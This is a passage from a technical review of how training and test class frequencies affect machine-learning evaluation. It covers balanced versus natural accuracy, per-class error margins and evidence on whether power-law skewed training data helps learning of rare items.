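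None of the changes to the agents closed the gap. Training the agent to reconstruct the image it sees is a form of self-supervised learning, which uses the input itself as the training target. This raised the rare scores by 3 to 5 points, and reconstructing the instruction as well brought the Playroom score to 66. Using a transformer, which has direct access to earlier moments, did not improve the rare scores. Chan and colleagues also changed the learning objective by using an algorithm that stores experiences and replays the most surprising ones more often. On a harder Playroom task, where the agent puts a toy in a named place, replaying surprising experiences more often raised success on rare toys from 36 to 44 percent. Each figure comes from three runs, and the spread between runs was often as large as the gain.

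In the third environment, Zipf's Labyrinth, IMPALA did no worse on the rarest tasks than on the average task. The environment has 30 tasks, whose training frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1, and scores are relative to human performance. IMPALA scored 55 percent at the training frequencies, 31 percent with all tasks weighted equally and 32 percent on the six rarest. Those six still made up about 5 percent of training, so they were far less rare than the rarest toys. When Chan and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the three scores were 45, 31 and 35 percent. IMPALA scored higher at the training frequencies than with equal weighting in both orders, so the gap can't come only from the frequent tasks being easier.

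### Choosing the test frequencies

Changing only the class frequencies in the test set can change which of two methods scores higher. *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhang, Hooi and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on ImageNet-LT and tested them on images with several class distributions. Its example of why this matters is a self-driving car trained in a city, where pedestrians are common and fallen stones are rare, and then used in the mountains. The ratios in the table compare the largest test class with the smallest.

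| Test frequencies | Ordinary training, percent correct | Balanced softmax, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as in training, ratio 50 | 66.1 | 63.2 |
| Same order, ratio 10 | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Same order, ratio 5 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Equal | 48.0 | 52.3 |
| Reversed order, ratio 50 | 27.6 | 40.8 |

The networks are the same in every row. Ordinary training gave about 68 percent accuracy on frequent classes, 41 percent on medium ones and 14 percent on rare ones in nearly every test, and only the mix of images changed. The overall score is a weighted average:

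overall accuracy = Σ q(c) · a(c)

Here a(c) is the accuracy on class c and q(c) is that class's share of the test images. With the per-class accuracies, anyone can calculate the overall score for any class frequencies they expect. This assumes that the images within each class are of the same kind in both settings, an assumption that Wan and colleagues state for their own balanced tests.

A tester can also get a balanced score from a natural test set by averaging the per-class accuracies with equal weights. This average is called balanced accuracy or macro recall. *GazeLT* (2025), a study of disease classification in chest X-rays, uses both a balanced and a natural test set, and reports balanced accuracy on the natural one.

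With a steep power law, however, a natural test set has too few rare images for this. Among 50,000 images from 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, about 840 classes would have fewer than ten images each on average, and the rarest class would more likely than not have none. Getting an average of 50 images of the rarest class would take about 4 million images in total. Collecting a balanced set and reweighting the results takes far fewer images.

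Reweighting also affects precision, the share of images the classifier assigns to a class that actually belong to it. In the earlier table of cats, chickens, lynxes and ducks, the classifier labelled 45 images "lynx", and 40 of them were lynxes, a precision of 89 percent. If the classes appeared at their training frequencies, precision would fall to 56 percent, although the classifier would still recognise 40 percent of lynxes.

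In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) proves that macro recall does not depend on the class frequencies of the test set, whereas average precision does. Macro F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, also depends on them. Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas, whose results can differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opitz examined 42 papers that introduced competitions in language classification and found that only 24 percent gave a formula for their score.

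### Groups, averages and the worst class

Most papers average accuracy over groups of classes, because a list of 1,000 accuracies is hard to read. Commonly, many-shot classes are those with more than 100 training images, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and they suit fixed datasets better than streams. With a power-law sampler at α = 1.5 and 1,000 classes, few-shot classes begin at about rank 34 after 10,000 draws, rank 157 after 100,000 and rank 727 after a million. A class can therefore move from few-shot to many-shot while its relative frequency stays the same. Groups based on rank, such as the rarest 200 classes, keep the same members throughout training.

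Averages within groups can still hide classes that fail completely. Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, examined six methods on ImageNet-LT with average accuracies from 44 to 59 percent, and each had at least one class with zero accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT, some few-shot classes did better than some many-shot ones, so the worst classes are not always the rarest.

Du and Wu recommend reporting the lowest accuracy of any class and the harmonic mean of the class accuracies, which is the number of classes divided by the sum of 1/a(c), where a(c) is the accuracy on class c. *Reviving Undersampling for Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) also argues for the harmonic mean, using an example of two classes with accuracies of 10 and 90 percent. The ordinary average is 50 percent, the geometric mean 30 percent and the harmonic mean 18 percent, so the weak class lowers the harmonic mean most.

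The harmonic mean of per-class accuracies may penalise weak classes too much when there are many classes. A single class at zero makes the harmonic mean zero, so Du and Wu replace zeros with a small number. Suppose 999 classes score 50 percent and one scores zero. Replacing the zero with 0.1 percent gives a harmonic mean of 33 percent, while replacing it with 0.01 percent gives 8 percent. If the classifier got just one of that class's 50 test images right, the harmonic mean would be 49 percent.

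The same fragility affects their main result on ImageNet-LT. Retraining the final layer of a strong network called PaCo with their loss doubled its harmonic mean from 22 to 44 percent, while its ordinary average fell from 58.5 to 55.6. The lowest class accuracy rose from 0 to 2 percent, or one image out of 50. The method probably does help weak classes, since the harmonic mean also rose on CIFAR-100-LT, where PaCo had no zero accuracies to replace. But the size of the gain on ImageNet-LT depends heavily on a few images.

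The lowest score among 1,000 classes is also partly due to bad luck. If every class had a true accuracy of 10 percent and were tested on 50 images, about five classes would score zero by chance. A tester can reduce this effect by using half of the test images to identify the worst classes and the other half to measure their accuracy.

### Sampling error

The uncertainty of a single class's accuracy depends on its number of test images, n. An approximate 95 percent margin of error is

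± 1.96 · √(a · (1 − a) / n)

For an accuracy of 40 percent, this gives ±14 percentage points with 50 images and ±30 points with 10. A class that scores 40 percent on ten images could easily have a true accuracy of 20 or 60 percent. The iNaturalist 2018 test set has three images per class, so each class can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Du and Wu leave the dataset out of their experiments for this reason.

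Averaging over rare classes makes the accuracy estimate much more precise. With 200 rare classes and 50 test images each, the margin of error for their average accuracy is about ±1 point. This margin covers only the choice of test images, and another training run might give a different result. When Terven and colleagues retrained the final layer on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200, accuracy on rare classes rose by 15.5, 21.2 and 5.3 points in three runs, an average of 14 points with a 95 percent interval from −6 to 34. On CIFAR-100-LT with a ratio of 100, the gains were 5.4, 5.4 and 4.7 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 6.1, so this smaller gain is better established.

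Both intervals come from paired runs, in which the two methods start from the same random seed, so differences between seeds largely cancel. *MARVEL* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison over seven runs. For rare classes, the runs should also vary which images the network trains on, because the network may do well or badly on a class with five photographs depending on which five they are. The runs should also vary which classes are rare. Chan and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per test, which gives a margin of about ±3 points, but they used only ten rare toys, so a few that are hard to recognise could lower the score.

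### Unseen classes and the time of the test

Testing a learner on a power-law stream requires deciding whether to count classes that haven't yet appeared. After 10,000 draws from 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, a typical learner has seen 422 of them. If it recognised all 422 perfectly and no others, it would score 98 percent on the next images in the stream, 100 percent on a balanced test of the classes it had seen, and 42 percent on a balanced test of all 1,000. Scoring known and new classes separately is clearest. *MARVEL* does this, and it tests both unseen classes that resemble the known ones and unseen classes that don't.

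A score taken at the end of a stream can differ from an average over the whole stream. *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (2026) reports both "last accuracy", after the final phase, and "average accuracy", the mean of the scores after each phase. A learner that scores 90, 70 and 50 percent after three phases has an average accuracy of 70 percent and a last accuracy of 50 percent. The average shows how useful the learner was along the way but is a poor measure of what it retained.

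If the training stream has no phases, the tester should test the classifier after fixed numbers of draws, always on the same images, and record how long ago each class last appeared. The classifier may score well on a rare class that appeared just before the test, then get worse at it. Because a rare class appears so few times, this timing could change its result considerably.

### Tuning and near-duplicates

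Researchers usually tune their methods on a validation set, separate from the training and test images. If the validation set is balanced, it can contain far more images of rare classes than the training set. *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment* (2024) sets aside 20 validation images from every class of CIFAR-100, then cuts the training data until the rarest class has about five, so the method is tuned on about four times as many images of that class as the network trains on. An engineer with only 25 images of a class would train on most of them, and the results in *Beyond Scarcity* suggest that this would help a great deal.

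How much this inflates the results depends on what the experimenter tunes. Choosing one number, such as the strength τ of logit adjustment, can extract only a little information from the extra images, while choosing separate settings for every class, or the best of many saved versions of the network, can extract more.

The alternative is a validation set with the same skew as the training data. *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (2023) validates this way and then tests on a balanced set. A skewed validation set is fairer but noisier. *AutoBalance* (2022), which tunes the loss function, points out that setting aside a fifth of CIFAR-100-LT for validation leaves one image for the smallest class, so it gives classes of similar frequency the same settings.

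Some experimenters avoid tuning on rare classes. Terven and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance and kept the final network. Chan and colleagues chose their settings using only scores at the training frequencies, so the tests on rare classes did not influence the choice, though other settings might have worked better for rare toys. Experimenters can also tune on a small long-tailed dataset built from classes that appear nowhere else in the experiment.

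Near-duplicates can inflate rare-class scores even without tuning. If a camera takes bursts of ten frames and a random 80 percent of all frames go into training, each test frame has an average of about seven near-copies in the training set. A frequent animal may appear in many bursts from many cameras, but all the frames of a rare one may come from a single afternoon, so its test score measures little more than memorization. The NACTI camera-trap test set had this flaw. Liu and Burghardt's network was almost perfect on it but scored between 36 and 64 percent overall on three outside collections.

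Splitting the data by burst keeps copies of training photographs out of the test set, and splitting it by camera also keeps the two sets from sharing backgrounds. If only one camera photographed a species, the tester then needs new photographs of it from elsewhere. Wan and colleagues examined a network that relies on the sea to recognise speedboats. Such a network can do well on a test set in which every speedboat is at sea, so the tester should add photographs of speedboats on trailers and of empty sea.

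### When a balanced score misleads

A balanced score does not measure how much harm a model's errors will do in use. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a disease. Model A misses five of the ten cases and raises 10 false alarms. Model B misses one case and raises 100 false alarms. A has the higher overall accuracy (98.5 against 89.9 percent), while B has the higher balanced accuracy (90 against 74.5 percent). Which model does less harm depends on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If a missed case is ten times as bad, A does less harm (60 units against 110, counting each false alarm as one unit), but if it is 50 times as bad, B does less (150 against 260).

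*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating medical image analysis, calls this measure expected cost and notes that, unlike balanced accuracy, it can reflect the class frequencies expected in use. The guide adds that users who care equally about all classes may still not want them to count equally in the score.

Balanced averages can also give great weight to trivial classes. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) notes that errors on the smallest classes can lower the score as much as errors on the largest. With 1,000 classes at α = 1.5, the 500 rarest determine half of the balanced score but contain only about 1 percent of the images. If many of them are obscure varieties that nobody needs to tell apart, a method can gain several points by distinguishing them better without becoming more useful.

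Weighting classes equally suits some purposes. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) defends it for automated judges that estimate how often AI models show various kinds of behaviour, since a judge that overlooks a rare kind would distort the comparison. Equal weights also suit most experiments with power-law training, which test whether a learner can acquire rare classes. Predicting performance in the same stream requires weighting classes by their natural frequencies instead. If experimenters publish per-class accuracies from a balanced test set, readers can calculate both averages.

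### A reporting checklist

1. Give the class frequencies of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of test images per class.
2. Report accuracy at natural frequencies and at equal frequencies, with the formula for each score and the result of guessing.
3. Define head and tail by rank, give the number of classes in each group, and publish the accuracy of every class.
4. Show which classes the model chooses when it gets rare ones wrong.
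5. Give margins of error for the test images and for repeated training runs, and vary which classes are rare.
6. Score unseen classes separately. For a stream, give the number of draws before each test.
7. State which images guided the tuning and how many came from rare classes.
8. Keep bursts, and where possible whole sites, on one side of the split between training and test data.
9. If the model has a practical use, state the expected class frequencies and the cost of each kind of error.

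## Deciding between skewed and balanced training data

Since 2022, several experiments have found advantages in training on power-law frequencies, sometimes even on tests that gave rare and frequent items equal weight. This is surprising because equal frequencies would be expected to work best for learning rare items. Most of these experiments did not involve classifiers, and the rest provide little evidence about skewed classes in ordinary classification.

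### Arithmetic and rearrangements

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch to calculate expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 without writing out intermediate steps. The numbers ran from 1 to 50. In one training set all 50 were equally frequent, and in the other their frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1 and randomly assigned ranks. The test used 100,000 expressions in which all the numbers were equally frequent. Averaged over four runs, the model trained on the power-law data got about 82 percent right, and the model trained on the balanced data got about 64 percent.

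In another task, a model read four rearrangements of five objects and had to give their combined result. It did not learn the task when all 120 possible rearrangements were equally frequent, but learned it almost perfectly when their frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and ranks assigned at random. Power-law frequencies also sped up learning on artificial school math problems and on questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the teacher of Bob's instructor?"

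Even the rare items in these experiments had many training examples, unlike a class with only five photographs. The least frequent number made up 0.44 percent of the numbers drawn, so it appeared in about 226,000 of the 10.2 million training expressions, in constantly changing combinations with other numbers.

### How frequent skills help rare ones

Wang and colleagues call each number with its operation, or each rearrangement, a skill. To explain the result, they analyse a simpler task in which each of d skills has a hidden value of +1 or −1. A training example lists k skills and gives only the product of their hidden values. If k is 4, a learner that already knows three of the values can work out the fourth from the product, but a learner that knows none of them can infer almost nothing about any single skill.

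Suppose there are 1,000 skills and the learner knows ten. If all skills are equally frequent, the chance that the other three skills in an example are among those ten is one in a million. At α = 1.5, the ten most frequent skills make up 78 percent of the draws, so if the learner knows those, the chance is about 47 percent.

The learner must still get its first few skills from somewhere. It stores a number w for each skill, starts with small random values and predicts the product of the numbers for the skills in the example. Wang and colleagues show that the average change to the number for skill j in one training step is

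change in w_j = η · k · p_j · (A^(k−1) · v_j − B^(k−1) · w_j)

Here η is the step size, p_j is the frequency of the skill and v_j is its hidden value. A is the sum of p · w · v over all skills, which measures how well the learner's numbers w agree with the hidden values. B is the sum of p · w², which measures how large the learner's numbers are. When these numbers start small enough, the term with A dominates.

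At the start, some of the random numbers agree with the hidden values and others disagree, so they partly cancel in A. With 1,000 equally frequent skills, they cancel almost completely, and A is typically about 3 percent of the size of the starting numbers. Under a power law with α = 1.5, a few frequent skills dominate the sum, and A is typically about 43 percent of that size. With k = 4 the formula cubes A, and the cube is about 2,500 times larger under the power law than under equal frequencies. The rarest skill comes up 81 times less often under the power law, but its first changes are still about 31 times larger.

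A then grows as the learner masters the frequent skills, which speeds up learning of all the others. (If A starts out negative, the learner reaches the hidden values with every sign reversed, which gives the same products when k is even.) Wang and colleagues found the same effect in the rearrangement task. Examples with one rare rearrangement produced a much larger gradient when the other three rearrangements came from the most frequent fifth than when they came from the middle of the frequency ranking.

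The advantage fades late in training because the changes to each number remain proportional to the skill's frequency. Once A is close to 1 it can't grow much, and the last errors on rare skills disappear slowly. In the rearrangement task, exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 were too low for the model to learn, while 1, 1.25 and 1.5 worked. The model trained at 1.5 learned fastest at first but had fallen behind by the end. These runs ranked the rearrangements in a regular order, starting with the one that changes nothing. With random ranks, an exponent of 1 was not enough.

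Wang and colleagues also prove bounds on the number of examples the simplified task requires. With equal frequencies, gradient-based learners need roughly d^(k/2) examples unless they perform a similarly large number of gradient calculations. With a power law whose exponent α is above 1, about d^(2α) examples are enough if k is even and stays fixed as d grows, and if the learner has the product form built in. For d = 1,000 skills, k = 8 and α = 1.5, these bounds are 10^12 and 10^9, ignoring constants.

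The power-law figure is lower only when k is greater than 4α. The experiments combined four operations or rearrangements, and for k = 4 and α = 1.5 the figures are d² under equal frequencies and d³ under the power law. The theorems therefore don't predict the advantage seen in the experiments, although the mechanism may well be the same. The model also learned the rearrangement task with equal frequencies when training began with shorter problems and moved on to longer ones, though its progress stalled at times. Adding the power law shortened the stalls.

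### Invented biographies

Arithmetic has rules that apply to every number, so training on frequent numbers can help a model with rare ones. One might not expect this with arbitrary facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. No attribute could be worked out from any other. The tests described the same people in new wording and weighted each person equally.

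The models first learned how common each answer was. Their performance then stayed level for a long time before they started to learn facts about individuals. During this plateau they were forming the internal connections that retrieve a fact from a name. To check this, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with the attention patterns (which determine the earlier words a model draws on at each point) of a model that had already passed the plateau. The restarted model had no plateau.

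The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. In runs of 16,000 steps, it was shortest at exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. Steeper skews lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted the few people who appeared most often. After the plateau, the speed of learning depended mainly on how often the rarest people appeared, which favours equal frequencies. A skew therefore helped most when training was short or there were many people to learn.

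Zucchet and colleagues got even better results by training first on a subset of the people and then equally on everyone, including that subset. When they trained a finished model only on new people, it quickly lost much of its knowledge of the original ones.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports that as models got larger, the loss on power-law data fell gradually, while the loss on uniform data stayed nearly flat up to a critical size and then dropped sharply. The gradual fall doesn't show that the models knew more rare items, since learning the frequent ones is enough to lower the loss.

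### Two results from image classification

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested power-law frequencies on images. A network saw eight handwritten characters with their labels, then had to label a ninth. It could use knowledge stored in its weights, or it could find the same character among the eight and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. In 90 percent of the training sequences, the ninth character's class appeared three times among the eight.

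Chan, Santoro and colleagues made 12,800 classes by rotating and mirroring the characters in Omniglot. With equal class frequencies, the network learned to use the context but stored no usable knowledge of the classes. As the power-law exponent rose, the network remembered the ten most frequent classes better and used the context less well. At an exponent of 1 it did both well, though the researchers caution that the best value may depend on how the network is trained.

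Stored knowledge of the other 12,790 classes stayed at chance for every exponent, including 0, so the test detected neither help nor harm from the skew to the network's memory of rare classes. The test would have missed small differences, because knowing another 20 classes would have raised the average by only 0.16 percentage points.

The in-context result matters for lifelong learning because the test used new classes. The network saw four examples of each of two new characters and then had to label another image of one of them. However, the test does not measure frequency bias, because Chan, Santoro and colleagues compared only the scores of the two labels in the sequence. A network that strongly preferred the labels of frequent classes could still have passed. The ability depended on having many classes that recurred within sequences, not on the skew, and it was also strong when all classes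 were equally frequent.

A second study kept the classes balanced but skewed how often individual objects appeared within each class. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez and colleagues counted how often each individual cup, chair or table appeared in infants' mealtime recordings. Over several days, the most common object in a category accounted for 48 percent of that category's appearances on average, ranging from 29 percent for chairs to 75 percent for tables.

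They then trained three image classifiers on six categories of six computer-generated objects each. In the skewed training sets, one object in each category supplied 35 percent of the category's images, while in the uniform sets each object supplied about 17 percent. A similar experiment used photographs of animals' faces. Across 62 training runs, the skewed sets improved accuracy on new objects and animals by about 3.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.8 to 4.8.

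Ramirez and colleagues offer much the same explanation as Smith and Slone, that many views of one object teach a learner how similar objects can vary. The animal experiment is weaker evidence for this, because the skewed sets included mirrored copies of photographs, and mirroring is a standard way to improve a classifier. The experiment with computer-generated objects does not have that problem. The result supports showing a classifier many views of a few individuals, which an experimenter can do while keeping class frequencies equal.

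### Frequency as a shortcut

The clearest evidence in this group against skewed data comes from language models that compare two things, such as the areas of France and Brazil. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 163-million-parameter models on ordinary text plus a small amount of text stating correct comparisons. (The first author, Yik Siu Chan, is not the Chan of the earlier studies.) At intervals during training, they measured how well the frequency of the two names, their order in the question and the true answer predicted a model's choices.

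With 0.1 percent of comparison text, the models first chose the name they had seen more often, then favoured one position in the question, and finally began to compare the values. The preference for frequent names peaked after about 200 steps and had mostly faded by step 1,000. But even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name.

A preference for frequent names may not fully explain that remaining gap. Large countries tend to appear more often in text, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency. Pairs in which the rarer country is larger may therefore be closer in size and harder to compare. The early preference is better established. In OLMo-2 32B, a much larger model, frequency was the best predictor of early choices in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where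 the frequent name is usually wrong.

Chan, Huang and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly. When they selected ordinary text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference became much weaker. When they balanced the comparison text too, the preference nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison earliest and most strongly. They acknowledge that selecting text by country also changes its topics, so part of the improvement could have another cause. They cite Zucchet and colleagues as finding that more balanced data shortens the plateau, but that paper reports the opposite.

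### Matching the frequencies in use

Skewed training can also help simply because later use is skewed. Novikov gives a formula for the best training frequencies of the learner that masters each situation at first sight. For K situations with frequencies p in use, and a budget of D training examples, the best training share of situation k is

π_k = 1 − (K − 1) · p_k^(−a) / Σⱼ p_j^(−a), with a = 1/(D − 1)

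The formula sets the training shares so that a little more training would be equally valuable for every situation. That value is proportional to p_k · (1 − π_k)^(D−1), where p_k is the frequency of situation k in use and (1 − π_k)^(D−1) is the chance that none of the other D − 1 examples covers it. If the formula gives a negative share, the learner should leave out the rarest situations and apply the formula to the rest.

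For 1,000 classes whose frequencies in use follow a power law with α = 1.5, a budget of 100 training examples should go entirely to the 70 or so most frequent classes. With 1,000 examples, training should cover about 670 classes, and from about 1,500 examples it should cover them all. With 10,000, the most frequent class should get 0.19 percent of the examples and the rarest 0.085 percent, although the most frequent will appear 31,600 times as often in use. These budgets are far too small for real networks, which need more than one example per class, but the best training frequencies should still become more equal as the budget grows.

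If all classes matter equally in use, the formula gives equal training frequencies at every budget, so skewed training can never improve this kind of learner's score on a balanced test. The model leaves out the fact that learning one item can make others easier to learn, and the gains from skewed training in arithmetic and biographies must come from this effect.

Some experimental evidence also supports matching the training data to the test data. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) studied networks that simulate atoms and compared ways of choosing their training data at a fixed budget. A method's relative performance depended strongly on how closely the mix of chemical elements and compounds in its training data matched that of the test set. Random selection was hard to beat when the test data came from the same collection as the training data.

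### What separates the cases

| What was skewed | Type of network | Effect of the skew |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or rearrangements within a problem | Sequence models | Higher accuracy when the test weighted all items equally |
| People in invented biographies | Language models | Faster start, then slower learning of rare people |
| Character classes | Image classifier that can use context | Stored knowledge of ten classes alongside in-context learning, with the rest at chance |
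| Individual objects within balanced classes | Image classifiers | Slightly higher accuracy on new objects |
| Countries and people in text | Language models | Preference for frequent names and slower learning of the correct comparison |

Whether rare items share parts or rules with frequent ones does not reliably predict whether skewed training helps them. Sharing could explain the arithmetic result, but two other results don't fit. A moderate skew helped with the biographies even though their facts were arbitrary, because the model retrieves every person's facts in the same way. Equal frequencies worked better for comparing countries, although that task also relies on a shared rule.

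In the country task, unlike in arithmetic, the frequent items are themselves possible answers. A model that has learned nothing about areas can lower its loss by naming the country it has seen most often. In arithmetic, a frequent number is only an input, and repeating it would rarely give the right result. Ordinary classifiers resemble the country task because their classes are the possible answers. The resulting bias toward frequent classes doesn't by itself rule out skewed training, since logit adjustment can remove the effect of the class prior after training.

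A stronger reason for doubt is that image classifiers don't seem to need skewed data. With equal frequencies, the arithmetic and biography models had to learn something shared before they could make much progress on individual items, and a skew helped them learn it sooner. But an image classifier can learn from a labelled photograph of a lynx at the start of training, even if it can't yet recognise a cat. Photographs of animals share features such as fur and legs, but a network can also learn these from an even mixture of classes.

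The limited evidence from classifiers agrees with this. *Beyond Scarcity* reports that drawing rare classes less often while the network learned its features made those features slightly worse. In Van Horn and Perona's experiments, rare bird species gained up to 5 points when other species had more photographs. But those photographs were extra, whereas a power-law sampler with a fixed budget can draw frequent classes more often only by drawing rare ones less often.

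An experimenter could test this explanation by using the same photographs in two tasks. In one, the network names the animal in each photograph. In the other, each kind of animal has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and the network sees four photographs and has to give the product of the animals' values. If the explanation is right, power-law frequencies should slow the learning of rare animals in the naming task and speed it up in the product task.

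### A decision procedure

1. Decide what the experiment is for. Skewed data is the right choice for studying frequency bias or learning from natural experience, even if it lowers accuracy, and the matched uniform run shows how much it does so. The remaining steps are for someone who wants the most accurate model.
2. Estimate how often each class will come up in use and how much each kind of error matters. If use is skewed and the training budget is small, start with the natural frequencies. With a larger budget, also try frequencies closer to equal.
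3. If all classes matter equally, start with equal frequencies, provided that the rare classes have enough different images. If they have only a handful, keep the natural frequencies and use balanced softmax.
4. Do a short run with equal frequencies and plot the training loss. If it falls steadily, there is little reason to add a skew. If it stays near the level of guessing, and the task involves combining items or retrieving facts, try several exponents. The rearrangement model failed at 0.75 and below, while the biography models left their plateau soonest at 0.6 to 0.8, so no single value is safe.
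5. If a skew gets the model past the plateau, try switching to equal frequencies from that point. Keep the frequent items in the data so that the model doesn't forget them.
6. If the frequent items are also possible answers, check which answers the model gives when it is wrong, and correct for the prior if necessary.
7. Repeat the comparison with different random ranks and more than one training budget, and report accuracy on the rarest items separately.

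Suppose a team is building an app to identify 1,000 kinds of plant and has 200 photographs of each. If hikers will use the app mainly for common plants, the team could reasonably start by training with the frequencies it expects in their photographs. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the ten most common plants would account for 39 percent of those photographs. However, with 200,000 photographs available for training, a more even mixture may do as well or better. If botanists will use the app to survey rare species, the team should train with equal frequencies.
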